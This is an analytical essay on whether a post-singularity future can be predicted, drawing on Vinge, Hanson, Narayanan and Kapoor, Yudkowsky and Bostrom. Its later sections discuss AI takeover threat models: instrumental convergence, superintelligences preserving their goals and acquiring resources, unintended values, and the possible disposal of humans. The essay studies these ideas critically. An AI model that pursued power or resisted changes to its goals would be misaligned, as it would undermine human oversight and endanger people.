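More restated the Surge four years later in an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). He expected the passage from human to posthuman life to be historically brief but gradual, with different people at different stages at the same time. His best guess was that it would happen around the middle of this century. But he thought posthuman life would probably be "largely if not completely incomprehensible to humans as we are today". So More rejected the sudden break but accepted much of Vinge's view about the limits of human understanding. Continuous change makes the next month easier to forecast because it will resemble this one, but it is much less help to someone in 2002 trying to forecast 2100.

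Kurzweil doubted that society would slow the change much. He claimed that two world wars and the Cold War had not affected the underlying trends at all, and he compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. If he is right, there is less friction than More supposed, but trends that steady would make at least some forecasting easier.

### Markets and weather

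In a 2011 blog post, the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo questioned whether an unpredictable future would be new. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he wrote, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. When a reader objected that we at least have a general idea of what the world will be like, Szabo asked how many people in the early 1950s envisioned life after the sexual revolution, or how many in the 1440s envisioned a society where most people could read.

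The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), where he wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It brought exponential but basically unpredictable growth in technology and profoundly disoriented the people who lived through it. Vinge, though, had expected superhuman minds to bring a greater change.

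Another of Szabo's readers pointed out that markets and weather are far from completely unpredictable. Investors don't know next Tuesday's share prices, but they know that shares have tended to rise over the long run and that extreme days are fairly common. People who argue about global warming disagree by only a few degrees. If the world after a singularity were only as unpredictable as the weather, we would know quite a lot about it.

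Szabo's examples show that being unable to predict some things is no sign of a special event, but they don't rule out that many kinds of forecast could fail together. An investor who cannot predict prices still relies on there being companies, courts and money next year. The strong unpredictability claim implies that we couldn't count on these either.

Szabo also used the standard economic idea of the division of labour to forecast that specialised programs would soundly beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. This looks wrong so far, since general-purpose chatbots have become some of the most widely used AI products. It is a small example of how familiar reasoning can apply to a new technology and still give a poor forecast.

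### Wages in a society of copied minds

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most thorough attempt to forecast the kind of world that Vinge considered unpredictable. An "em", short for emulation, is an uploaded human mind. Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before any other AI able to do most human jobs, and applied mainstream economics and other established science to their work, cities and social lives.

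One of his central predictions is that wages would fall close to the cost of running a copy. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Once one em can do a job, making another costs very little, because the copy needs no childhood or training.
2. As long as an em earns more than its running costs, somebody can profit by making another.
3. Each new copy adds to the supply of labour, which pushes the wage down.
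4. Copying stops being profitable only when the wage has fallen to about the cost of the em's hardware, energy and cooling.

Suppose an em programmer earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, and each doubling in the number of programmers cuts the wage by 20%. The wage reaches $2 after about 14.4 doublings, with about 22,000 times as many programmers. A human population that doubled every 25 years would take 360 years to grow that much, while ems that doubled every day would take about two weeks. Economists use much the same model to explain how rising population kept most farmers near subsistence for most of history. Hanson mainly changed how long it takes to produce another worker. The economy would still be far richer, since 22,000 programmers at $2 an hour together earn $44,000 an hour, where one had earned $50.

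The result depends on several assumptions. Copying must be legal as well as cheap, and there must be enough hardware to run the copies. In each line of work, at least one capable person must be willing to work for little more than running costs, since copies of that person could fill the market. Demand for labour must grow more slowly than supply. Governments and cartels must be unable to hold wages up. If the law allowed only ten times as many programmers, the wage in the example above would fall to about $24 and stay there. Finally, there must be nothing cheaper than an em that can do the same job.

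Reviewers mostly attacked the assumptions. They often doubted that emulations would come before other kinds of AI, and that doubt has grown stronger since, because language models have succeeded while nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thought people would choose very docile minds to copy, so ems would be more like slaves than independent workers. The blogger Scott Alexander thought Hanson's world was not strange enough, because a society able to copy minds and experiment on them would probably learn to alter them too.

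Alexander's objection weakens the wage prediction less than it weakens much of the rest of the book. Wages would fall given only cheap copying and competition, and altered minds could compete just as well as unaltered ones. Forecasts about how ems would make friends or practise religion assume that ems would keep human habits. Hanson also said much less about what would follow the age of ems, which he thought might last only a year or two by the calendar.

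### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this view today is set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count powerful general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to change society in the same way, over decades and through many human decisions.

In slides accompanying the paper, Narayanan separates four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products for tasks such as making simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what has become possible. This resembles More's argument, but it sets out the sources of delay in order. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that many limits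 on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI could not overcome them just by improving its own design.

Some of their evidence for slow adoption is striking. Almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But the same guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which suggests that a design change can sometimes remove a barrier quickly. These figures also describe humans adopting AI, so they are weak evidence of how fast organisations would change if AI systems ran them.

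Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident about forecasting than Hanson. They say that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that no one knows what the social effects of AI will be in three to five years, even if its capabilities stay as they are. Most observers did not foresee the spread of AI companions, and the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They therefore want institutions to build resilience, the ability to respond to surprises, instead of relying on predictions.

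They also accept that prediction has a horizon. In their essay they describe a world with much more advanced AI, and they write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They compare our position to that of people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This sounds rather like Vinge's weak claim, but they expect the horizon to move forward as people approach it, leaving time to prepare for whatever comes next.

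Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They think such forecasts contain some error that nobody can remove, and that good teams already come close to that limit. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for the best possible forecasting accuracy, so we have no reason to think that humans have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and not only on biology. That is true, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because better AI could also improve the human forecasts. If their prediction holds, even a greater intelligence would forecast geopolitical events little better than trained humans do.

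*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems gradually become able to take over much of what humans do. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, says the view that AI is normal technology is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the view false. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), who are sympathetic to the view, are similarly suspicious of the other side. In *AI as Social Technology*, they criticise authors who treat artificial general intelligence as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

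The more serious disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over whether this could happen very quickly. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the field was nowhere close to it, and that outside bottlenecks would prevent it from producing superintelligence anyway. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement was achieved. They had also said that if they were wrong, they would probably be entirely wrong. Their framework is therefore much stronger as a forecast of the years before a singularity than as support for claims about the period after one.

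### If agents merge, share goals or stop trading

Economic reasoning usually starts from separate agents with their own aims. In 1998 Bostrom expected that people could use economic rationality to predict some of the behaviour of independent, competing superhuman agents, but he suspected there might not be several of them.

Merging alone would not make the method fail. Suppose all the em programmers in the earlier example agree to act as a single seller. They would maximize profit at about 6,600 copies for each original programmer, instead of 22,000, and charge about $3 an hour instead of $2. Economists have models for both one seller and many, but the forecaster has to know which one applies. Choosing wrongly here would make the predicted number of programmers wrong by a factor of more than three.

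Companies already merge and split, as Sullivan observed in the 1998 debate, and economists still make forecasts about them. Colleagues in a company don't usually charge each other for their time. Since Ronald Coase's work in 1937, economists have explained why some activity takes place inside firms and some in markets by comparing the costs of each. Short-lived mergers would be harder to analyse. Chislenko expected lasting structures to give way to small units assembled temporarily for a particular purpose. Forecasting wages would be difficult if workers existed so briefly that it was unclear who was being paid.

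Shared goals would take more away from the forecaster. If the programmers and their employer want exactly the same thing, the wage is only a bookkeeping entry, and a forecaster who predicts that it will fall to $2 has predicted nothing about how anyone will live. Scarcity would remain, because hardware that is running a programmer cannot run a physicist at the same time. A forecaster could still ask how many of each the group would run. But market prices give some evidence of what people want, and if trade stopped, the forecaster would have to find out the group's goals in some other way.

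## The case that results can be predicted even when actions cannot

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can say in advance exactly what a smarter agent will do, but he argued that someone who knows its goal can often predict the outcome. A forecaster who knew what a group of superhuman minds wanted might therefore have little need for market prices.

The essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. He can't guess whether the friend will turn left or right, yet he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be equally confident if the friend lived across town and took completely different streets. An astronomer predicts an eclipse by calculating forward from the current positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The passenger can make his prediction without working out the intermediate steps or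 even knowing where the trip began, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player trying to guess the next move can only pick the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess whichever of them is to play. But he gives Kasparov a higher probability of winning because he believes Kasparov is the better player.

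*Vingean uncertainty* is Arbital's name for our state of mind when, as an agent becomes more capable, we grow less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their results.

### How chess ratings put numbers on it

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess makes the effect measurable. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

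expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Leaving draws aside, the expected score is the probability of winning. If that probability is p, the uncertainty about the winner, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The last column below gives the skill of a forecaster who always states p, against a baseline of 0.5.

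| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits | 0.67 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.96 |

An observer can work out all of this from the two players' ratings without knowing the rules of chess, but the ratings don't help predict the moves. White has 20 legal first moves, and someone with no idea which are good has log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of uncertainty about which one the stronger player will choose. That is over fifty times the uncertainty about who will win when the stronger player has an 800-point lead.

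Arbital points out that an observer who gives each of the 20 moves a 5% chance is at least well calibrated, meaning that things they call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. Readers of *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the same subject, objected that someone can be well calibrated while knowing very little. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, someone who gives each side 50% is perfectly calibrated but has missed the most important fact about the coin. The readers were right, so skill is the better measure here. The observer has almost no skill at predicting the moves but a great deal at predicting the result.

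### Strong play and noise

Another reader of the essay pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable from move to move, yet you can predict just as easily that you will win. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* on LessWrong discussed a pinball machine, whose ball bounces unpredictably but always ends up at the bottom. So a process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable end without intelligence. Yudkowsky had made the narrower claim, which Yampolskiy placed at the head of his paper, that an intelligent agent is unpredictable in a different way from a random number generator.

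Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks its move at random with those probabilities. You would predict any single move the same way for both programs, but not the result of a whole game. If in every position you unknowingly give 5% of your probability to moves that would lose the game, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one of them over 40 moves, while Deep Blue will nearly always avoid them. A surprising move should therefore make you more optimistic about beating RandomBlue but less optimistic about beating Deep Blue, which has probably found something you missed.

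You can calculate where a pinball ends up from the odds of each bounce, but you can't calculate how a game against Deep Blue ends from your odds for each of its moves, because you can't work out what the moves lead to. If you could, you would play as well as Deep Blue does. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that a player able to solve chess would give all the probability to winning moves, so a lottery that picked moves according to those odds would also play perfectly.

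Predicting the result therefore doesn't require predicting the moves. Even if Vinge is right that superhuman minds would do things we cannot anticipate, we might still know something about the outcome.

### What the chess example takes for granted

Anyone watching a chess game knows that both players want to win. Suppose the stronger player leads by 800 rating points, but you are only 60% sure that he is trying to win, and think that otherwise he is trying to lose. The probability that he wins is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Your uncertainty about the winner goes back up to 0.97 bits, so you have lost nearly everything you learned from the ratings. The forecast depends more on getting the goal right as the player becomes more capable.

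The observer also needs a large gap in ability and some way to measure it. Deep Blue is a rather awkward example because its programmers knew it would try to win but had no grounds for confidence that it would beat Kasparov. It lost their 1996 match 4–2 and won the 1997 rematch by only 3½–2½, the expected score for a rating lead of just under 60 points.

Even a measured rating gap simplifies the difference in skill between two players. Under Elo's formula, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so if A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, A should beat C at odds of 100 to 1. This works only if skill behaves like a single quantity. The blogger apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a short story in which a character describes an Elo difference as many small differences in skill that mostly point the same way, weighted by the positions likely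 to come up in play. If unfamiliar positions come up, the weights change. There is no rating for running a world, and a mind far ahead of people in chemistry might be only a little ahead of them at persuading a parliament.

I think the fixed rules of chess matter most, though they are the easiest to overlook. Checkmate stays the same however clever the players become. Outside chess, a more capable agent may find a way round whatever we took to be the result. Suppose the friend wants to get his passenger to Paris. We confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport, but he owns a teleporter and doesn't go there. The prediction fails because he is more capable than anyone thought, and because we mistook one of his actions, reaching the airport, for the result. A forecaster has to know which outcomes an agent wants for their own sake and which it would drop as soon as it found something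 better.

### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the whole future. He called his proposal the track hypothesis, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they will be able to influence its values.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to them.
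4. The world will therefore move towards the state that contains the most of whatever the superintelligence values, and remain there.
5. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people will probably hold at about the time when someone builds the first superintelligence.

Each plausible value defines an end state, and a "track" is a course of events that inevitably leads to that state once the world is on it. A forecaster can then consider a short list of possible values instead of an endless list of possible futures. If there were eight equally likely values, the uncertainty would be three bits, and the forecaster could start to reduce it by finding out what powerful people want.

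Bostrom thought a superintelligence would not necessarily rebel and take up a worthier purpose, although some people expect this of any sufficiently intelligent machine. He considered such a tendency at most a law of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it.

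That exception assumes that builders get the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with other values, but he treated this as the result of a serious mistake. Companies now train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out the systems' goals, and nobody can yet reliably check what goals a trained system has. Unintended values therefore look much more likely than they did in 1998. If a superintelligence might have values that no influential person holds, step 5 no longer gives a short list.

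Bostrom himself noted that even if we knew which value would prevail, it might be hard to calculate which physical structure would satisfy it. He asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. A forecaster could be certain that this was the goal and still not know whether the future would contain brains, computers or something nobody has thought of. Similarly, someone who is sure that Kasparov will win a chess game still doesn't know which of the vast number of winning positions it will end in.

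The hypothesis also holds only if one set of values prevails. If several superintelligences with different values share power, they may produce a world that none of them wants. For example, two superintelligences that each want to build monuments might spend most of their resources defending themselves from each other. A forecaster would then have to know how strong each one was and what bargains they could enforce, which is closer to how Hanson forecasts. In his society of copied minds, wages fall to the cost of running a mind even though no worker wants that.

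### A wave of colonisation

Bostrom was more confident that, on nearly any path, a superintelligence would start to colonise space. He expected its colonies to spread out from Earth as a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had already set out premises that would support predicting results without predicting actions. A civilisation at our level that prospers for another few hundred years will probably learn to build machines that copy themselves from raw materials found in space. It could then expand in all directions at perhaps a tenth of the speed of light, using few resources, and there is a significant chance that it would choose to. At that speed, its colonies would cross the galaxy in about a million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion.

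Bostrom used these premises to ask why we see no sign that anyone else has done this. He argued that if life had arisen independently on Mars, it must also have arisen on very many other planets, and we would almost certainly have noticed a wave of colonisation by now. Since we have not, at least one of his premises about how often intelligence evolves or what civilisations do once they have it would have to be false.

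The lack of any visible alien civilisations should make us less sure of Bostrom's prediction that advanced civilisations colonise space, though it doesn't refute it, since we may be alone. Suppose we start out 80% confident that they colonise space, assuming for simplicity that either all of them do or none do, and think it equally likely that such civilisations are common or that there are no others nearby. If they were common and colonised space, we would have seen them, which rules out a combination with a probability of 0.4. Colonisation accounts for 0.4 of the remaining 0.6, so our confidence falls from 80% to 67%. Vinge had suggested that other civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with, but Bostrom rejected this because he expected even very strange minds to spread.

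### Means that suit almost any end

Matter and energy are useful for most large projects, whether the goal is to increase happiness or to build park benches. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. Bostrom later listed several such means, including surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

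Arbital illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. We might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electrical power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, we could be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. If the thesis is right, the forecaster's ignorance of a superintelligence's values matters less than the 60% example suggested, because most values would lead to the same behaviour in the respects the forecaster asks about.

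A small calculation shows why one might think results can be predicted even when actions cannot. An agent must choose between a path that leads to a single outcome and a path that leaves three others open. If chance alone decides how much the agent likes each of the four, its favourite lies on the second path three times in four. If the second path leaves 99 outcomes open, the favourite lies there 99 times in 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

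The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) examined the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and make choices that allow more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

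Random desires don't favour acquiring resources if they concern every detail of how the future goes. An agent with such desires is as likely to prefer a future in which it gives its resources away as one in which it hoards them. Resources help only agents whose desires depend on getting something done.

A defender can reply that people will not pick desires at random. They will build superintelligences to run companies, cure diseases or win wars, and energy and computing power help with all of these. I find this reply convincing, but it changes the argument. Rationality alone no longer supports the prediction, since a rational agent that wanted only to keep one museum clean would have little use for the resources of another star. The prediction also depends on what people will want machines for and whether the machines will end up wanting it too.

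Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) criticised even the tendency that Gallow had accepted. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. One reply is that an agent deciding today whether to allow such a change can foresee that its present goal will suffer. That seems right to me for an agent that plans ahead and controls its own future. But goals could still change without any decision, contrary to step 2 of the track hypothesis.

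Competition is another reason to expect superintelligences to gather resources. If only one of ten superintelligences wants to expand, it may eventually control most of the matter within reach. With many agents, it is harder to predict whose values will prevail but easier to predict that at least one agent will expand.

### One decision-maker with fixed values

Forecasting would be easier if there were no rivals and goals did not change. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making body at the top level a singleton. *What is lock-in* reports a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that builds on this term. Under this definition, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly whatever human minds can) creates a singleton whose values stay the same over time, those values are locked in.

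Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the strongest version of this argument in *AGI and lock-in*. They say that the long-term future of intelligent life is currently unpredictable, but that AGI could change this by making it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Their argument is about whether this would be possible, not whether anyone will do it.

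Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors see things differently. A digital institution could avoid this by keeping several copies of its founding values and regularly restoring every copy to the majority version. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of picking up a particular error between checks. With three copies, the error would reach a majority at about three checks in 10,000. With five copies, it would do so at about one check in 100,000.

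To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of collapse no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would be superb for a human state, but it would give an even chance of lasting only about 7,000 years.

Copying also doesn't protect against errors that all the copies share. Suppose the institution has a rule that nobody may be altered without consent, and then meets minds that merge in the morning and separate at night. It would have to decide whose consent counts. The copies could all agree on the rule's wording and still settle on an interpretation that the institution's founders would have hated. The institution could preserve the founders' minds and ask them, but they might not know the answer either.

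Forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they reach, but lock-in would change that. If values are going to be locked in early, most of the uncertainty is about which values those will be, and it need not grow afterwards. A forecaster today who thinks eight sets of values are equally likely has three bits of uncertainty about which will be in force in the year 10,000, and the same three bits for the year 1,000,000. Someone living just after the lock-in would have almost no uncertainty and could predict the government's aims a million years ahead, though chaos might still prevent them from predicting the next month's weather.

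### What no agent can do

In 1998, Nielsen proposed an approach to prediction that doesn't require knowing anyone's goals. He had often heard the argument that superhuman minds will be able to do anything the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict what they will do is pointless. He replied that we know little about what those laws allow, but that we can start learning now by ruling out possibilities.

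His best-known example comes from special relativity. Anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that nobody can do either. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so if a mind were split between here and there, one half would wait more than eight years for a reply from the other, however intelligent the mind was. A wave of colonisation that set out a thousand years ago cannot have gone further than a thousand light-years.

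Nielsen also described how two groups of researchers discovered in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof uses only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Existing theories may also imply other limits on future technology that no one has noticed yet.

Some limits come from computer science. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of a logic circuit, given only a compressed description of it. A description a few hundred bits long can specify a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary step-by-step method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the description. Nielsen said that the proof extends to quantum computers. Most experts would expect the same limit to apply to them, but nobody has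 proved it. The result also rules out only methods that solve every case, and a superintelligence might need to solve only the easy ones.

Intelligence even has a theoretical limit. In a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after AGI, Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) place machine intelligence on a continuum that ends in Universal AI, which exists only in theory. One of them, Marcus Hutter, had earlier defined such an ideal reasoner mathematically, though no computer can run it exactly.

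Our physics may be wrong, but claims that something is impossible seem much safer when they rest on a general principle than when they rest on a list of known mechanisms. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and its judgement has survived both relativity and quantum mechanics. But in 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought it almost certain that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 500 million years, when the true figure is about 4.5 billion. He had worked from the heat sources that physicists knew about, which did not include nuclear fusion, though he allowed that there might be unknown ones.

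If we trust current physics this far, these exclusions refute the strong unpredictability claim. Nielsen admitted that such constraints were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, and noted that this is already hard to forecast in our own society.

### Which answers depend on the goal

A forecaster can test a prediction about superhuman minds by imagining that they have a different goal and seeing whether the answer changes.

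| Question | If the goal were different | Forecast made before a singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will anyone have sent a signal faster than light? | Same answer | Confident no |
| Will superhuman minds use far more energy than people do now? | Same answer for most large projects | Probably yes |
| Will there still be humans? | Answer may reverse | As good as our knowledge of the goal |
| Which design will they choose for their first power station? | Even the right goal doesn't settle it | Little better than a guess |

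This approach works well for energy. The Sun gives out about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so an agent with a large enough project of any kind has a reason to collect more of it. This reasoning applies whether the agent wants the power to create happiness or to build park benches, but it assumes that the project is large and that the agent doesn't find a better source.

Human survival is much harder to predict. A superintelligence that wanted people to flourish would keep them, while one with an unrelated goal, such as making park benches, might use their atoms as material. A third might keep a few thousand people out of historical interest. Greater intelligence makes each of these outcomes more certain once the goal is given, but it doesn't help us predict the goal. Whether people would be free or have any say in what happened to them is hard to predict for the same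 reason. To forecast these outcomes, studying who is building the first superintelligences and how well they can control those systems' goals is more useful than studying superintelligence in general.

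## The case that people who merge with machines would keep their foresight

Everyone who now tries to forecast what a superintelligence will want has an ordinary human brain. Several participants in the 1998 debate, and later Ray Kurzweil, expected forecasters to change along with the world. If people can extend their thinking with machines, the limit of their foresight may keep receding as they approach it.

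### A horizon belongs to whoever is looking

Chislenko's "Concept Horizon" was a limit on foresight that observers reach at different points and that keeps moving away from them. It resembles the horizon at sea, which is about 5 kilometres away for a person standing on a beach and about 36 kilometres away for the same person on top of a 100-metre cliff. Chislenko also thought that the best views might belong to organisations, such as research conglomerates that built increasingly accurate models of a whole civilisation even when no unaugmented individual could keep up with events.

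Michael Lorrey, another member of the Extropians list, developed the idea in a reply to Hanson's complaint of 16 September 1998 about Vinge. Lorrey took the singularity to be the horizon beyond which a person can't envision the future. He argued that this horizon comes closer as technology speeds up, but that the same technology also makes people more intelligent, so they should be able to imagine more of the future. He drew a curve of advancement over time with the observer at the origin. As the observer advances, the curve steepens, but the observer also sees further up it and still feels like an ordinary human. Lorrey concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it.

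He accepted that people who fell behind would see things very differently. Groups at different stages could live on the same planet and be unable to understand one another, an extreme "generation gap" based more on software versions than on age. He thought some people in 1998 already saw internet enthusiasts as past the horizon.

Part of Lorrey's conclusion is true only by definition, since nobody can reach the limit of their own view. The rest depends on the observer's view growing enough to offset the faster change, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

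Vinge answered on 19 September, in a post that Hanson passed on to the list. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and he liked the word's implication that change is ongoing. This was a substantial concession, because his 1993 essay had described an opaque wall that people as they are could not see past, and he now allowed that someone might improve enough to do so. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected so great a change that it would be unclear whether someone who went through it was still the same person.

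### Steep from a distance, smooth from within

In *The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that a human brain is limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second, and that civilisation in 2099 will perform 10^60. He asked how such brains could imagine what that civilisation would think and do, and answered that they could, in part. Physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, and he thought present-day thinking was powerful enough to have "meaningful insights" into what the singularity implies. So he rejected the strong unpredictability claim even for unaugmented people.

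He expected people who merged with machines to do much better. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the book's first chapter, he wrote that by the middle of this century technology would be growing so fast that, to "unenhanced biological humanity", it would seem to break the continuity of history. The apparent break reflected the limits of today's minds, since the growth would remain finite and people would become vastly smarter as they merged with their technology. He imagined 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of it to make themselves more intelligent still.

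In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept to this view and to his date of about 2045. He expected nanotechnology to connect brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, giving people millions of times their biological computing power. He explained that he used the word "singularity" because we cannot comprehend such a shift with our current intelligence. But as the transition happens, he wrote, "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

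Adapting requires less than foresight does. A driver at night can steer round each bend as the headlights reveal it, without knowing where the road leads, and merged people might cope with each change in the same way. Kurzweil's "quickly enough" also depends on whether people's understanding keeps pace with the growth of what there is to understand. He could be right about how fast their understanding will grow but wrong that this is fast enough.

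Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a related claim about how change feels to people living through it. In *The Merge*, Altman (2017) argued that people and machines had already begun to merge, and that few had noticed because the process was gradual. He used "merge" broadly, to cover both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve. He expected the 2030s to sound overwhelming in advance but feel manageable at the time.

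An exponential curve looks the same relative to every point on it. If a quantity doubles every two years, then from any date, its level ten years ahead is 32 times higher and its level ten years back is 32 times lower. Someone in 2050 would therefore see the same shape as someone in 2030.

However, people can't tell from a smooth curve what they will find further along it. Altman wrote in the same essay that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. As evidence that people adapt, he asked readers to remember how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020. Most people had got used to it by 2025, but if it would have sounded incredible in 2020, they had not foreseen it, which counts slightly against the claim that people see ahead. The example also has little to do with merging, since he expected many people to go on living much as before and only some to "plug in".

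Even Vinge once used a gentler image than a wall, saying that the experience would be like seeing new mountains rise on the horizon, according to the newsletter The Hypothesis. But a change that feels smooth almost to the end could still end badly. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi (2025) objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

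### What each kind of merger would add

Forecasters do better if they can think for longer, remember more, learn more facts, use better models or combine their judgement with other people's. Some ways of merging with machines would help with these much more than others.

Working closely with AI is the route to merging that people already use. Vinge called the general approach intelligence amplification, and in 1993 he thought it was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and he wanted decision-support systems in which the user guided the program as much as the program informed the user.

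By 1998 Vinge had become less optimistic about the timing. In the list of likelihoods that Hanson forwarded, he ranked a very rapid takeoff from distributed computer systems first, no singularity at all second, and intelligence amplification tied for third. He agreed that intelligence amplification might develop slowly, but thought it could then become explosive, or emerge from research that seemed irrelevant to the public.

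An AI system gives its user a great deal of knowledge and calculation, and experiments can measure how much this improves forecasts. But the user still has to read the answers and decide whether to believe them, so the two are far from being one thinker. If merging means becoming one thinker, Altman's friendship with a chatbot would not count.

Biological enhancement might improve memory, attention or the ability to build models, and it would leave people recognisably human. But it would be slow, since a child born with an improved brain in 2027 would not turn 18 until 2045, the year Kurzweil expects the singularity. The improved brain would also still rely on electrochemical signals, which travel at about 100 metres per second in mammals. Kurzweil calculated that machines can send signals at least three million times faster.

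Uploading would add speed first. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would have the equivalent of 2.7 years to think about tomorrow. That would help with questions where the facts are available but the analysis is slow, such as whether a complicated treaty contains a loophole, but not with predicting tomorrow's lottery numbers. Vinge similarly said on the list that the most conservative kind of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, and that people who only sped up "would not become much greater within themselves". Chislenko had the same worry about computers. He wrote that if engineers can model a small insect's intelligence today and get a million times more speed and memory, they will have a lot of very fast insects.

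Faster thinking would also make a horizon that seems long to the forecaster short on the calendar. Suppose that everyone in a society of uploads thinks and works 1,000 times faster than people do now, and that each can see 20 years ahead in their own time. As far as they can tell, they have kept as much foresight as a good forecaster has today. But those 20 years last about a week on the calendar, so an unaugmented neighbour who used their best forecasts would get about a week's warning.

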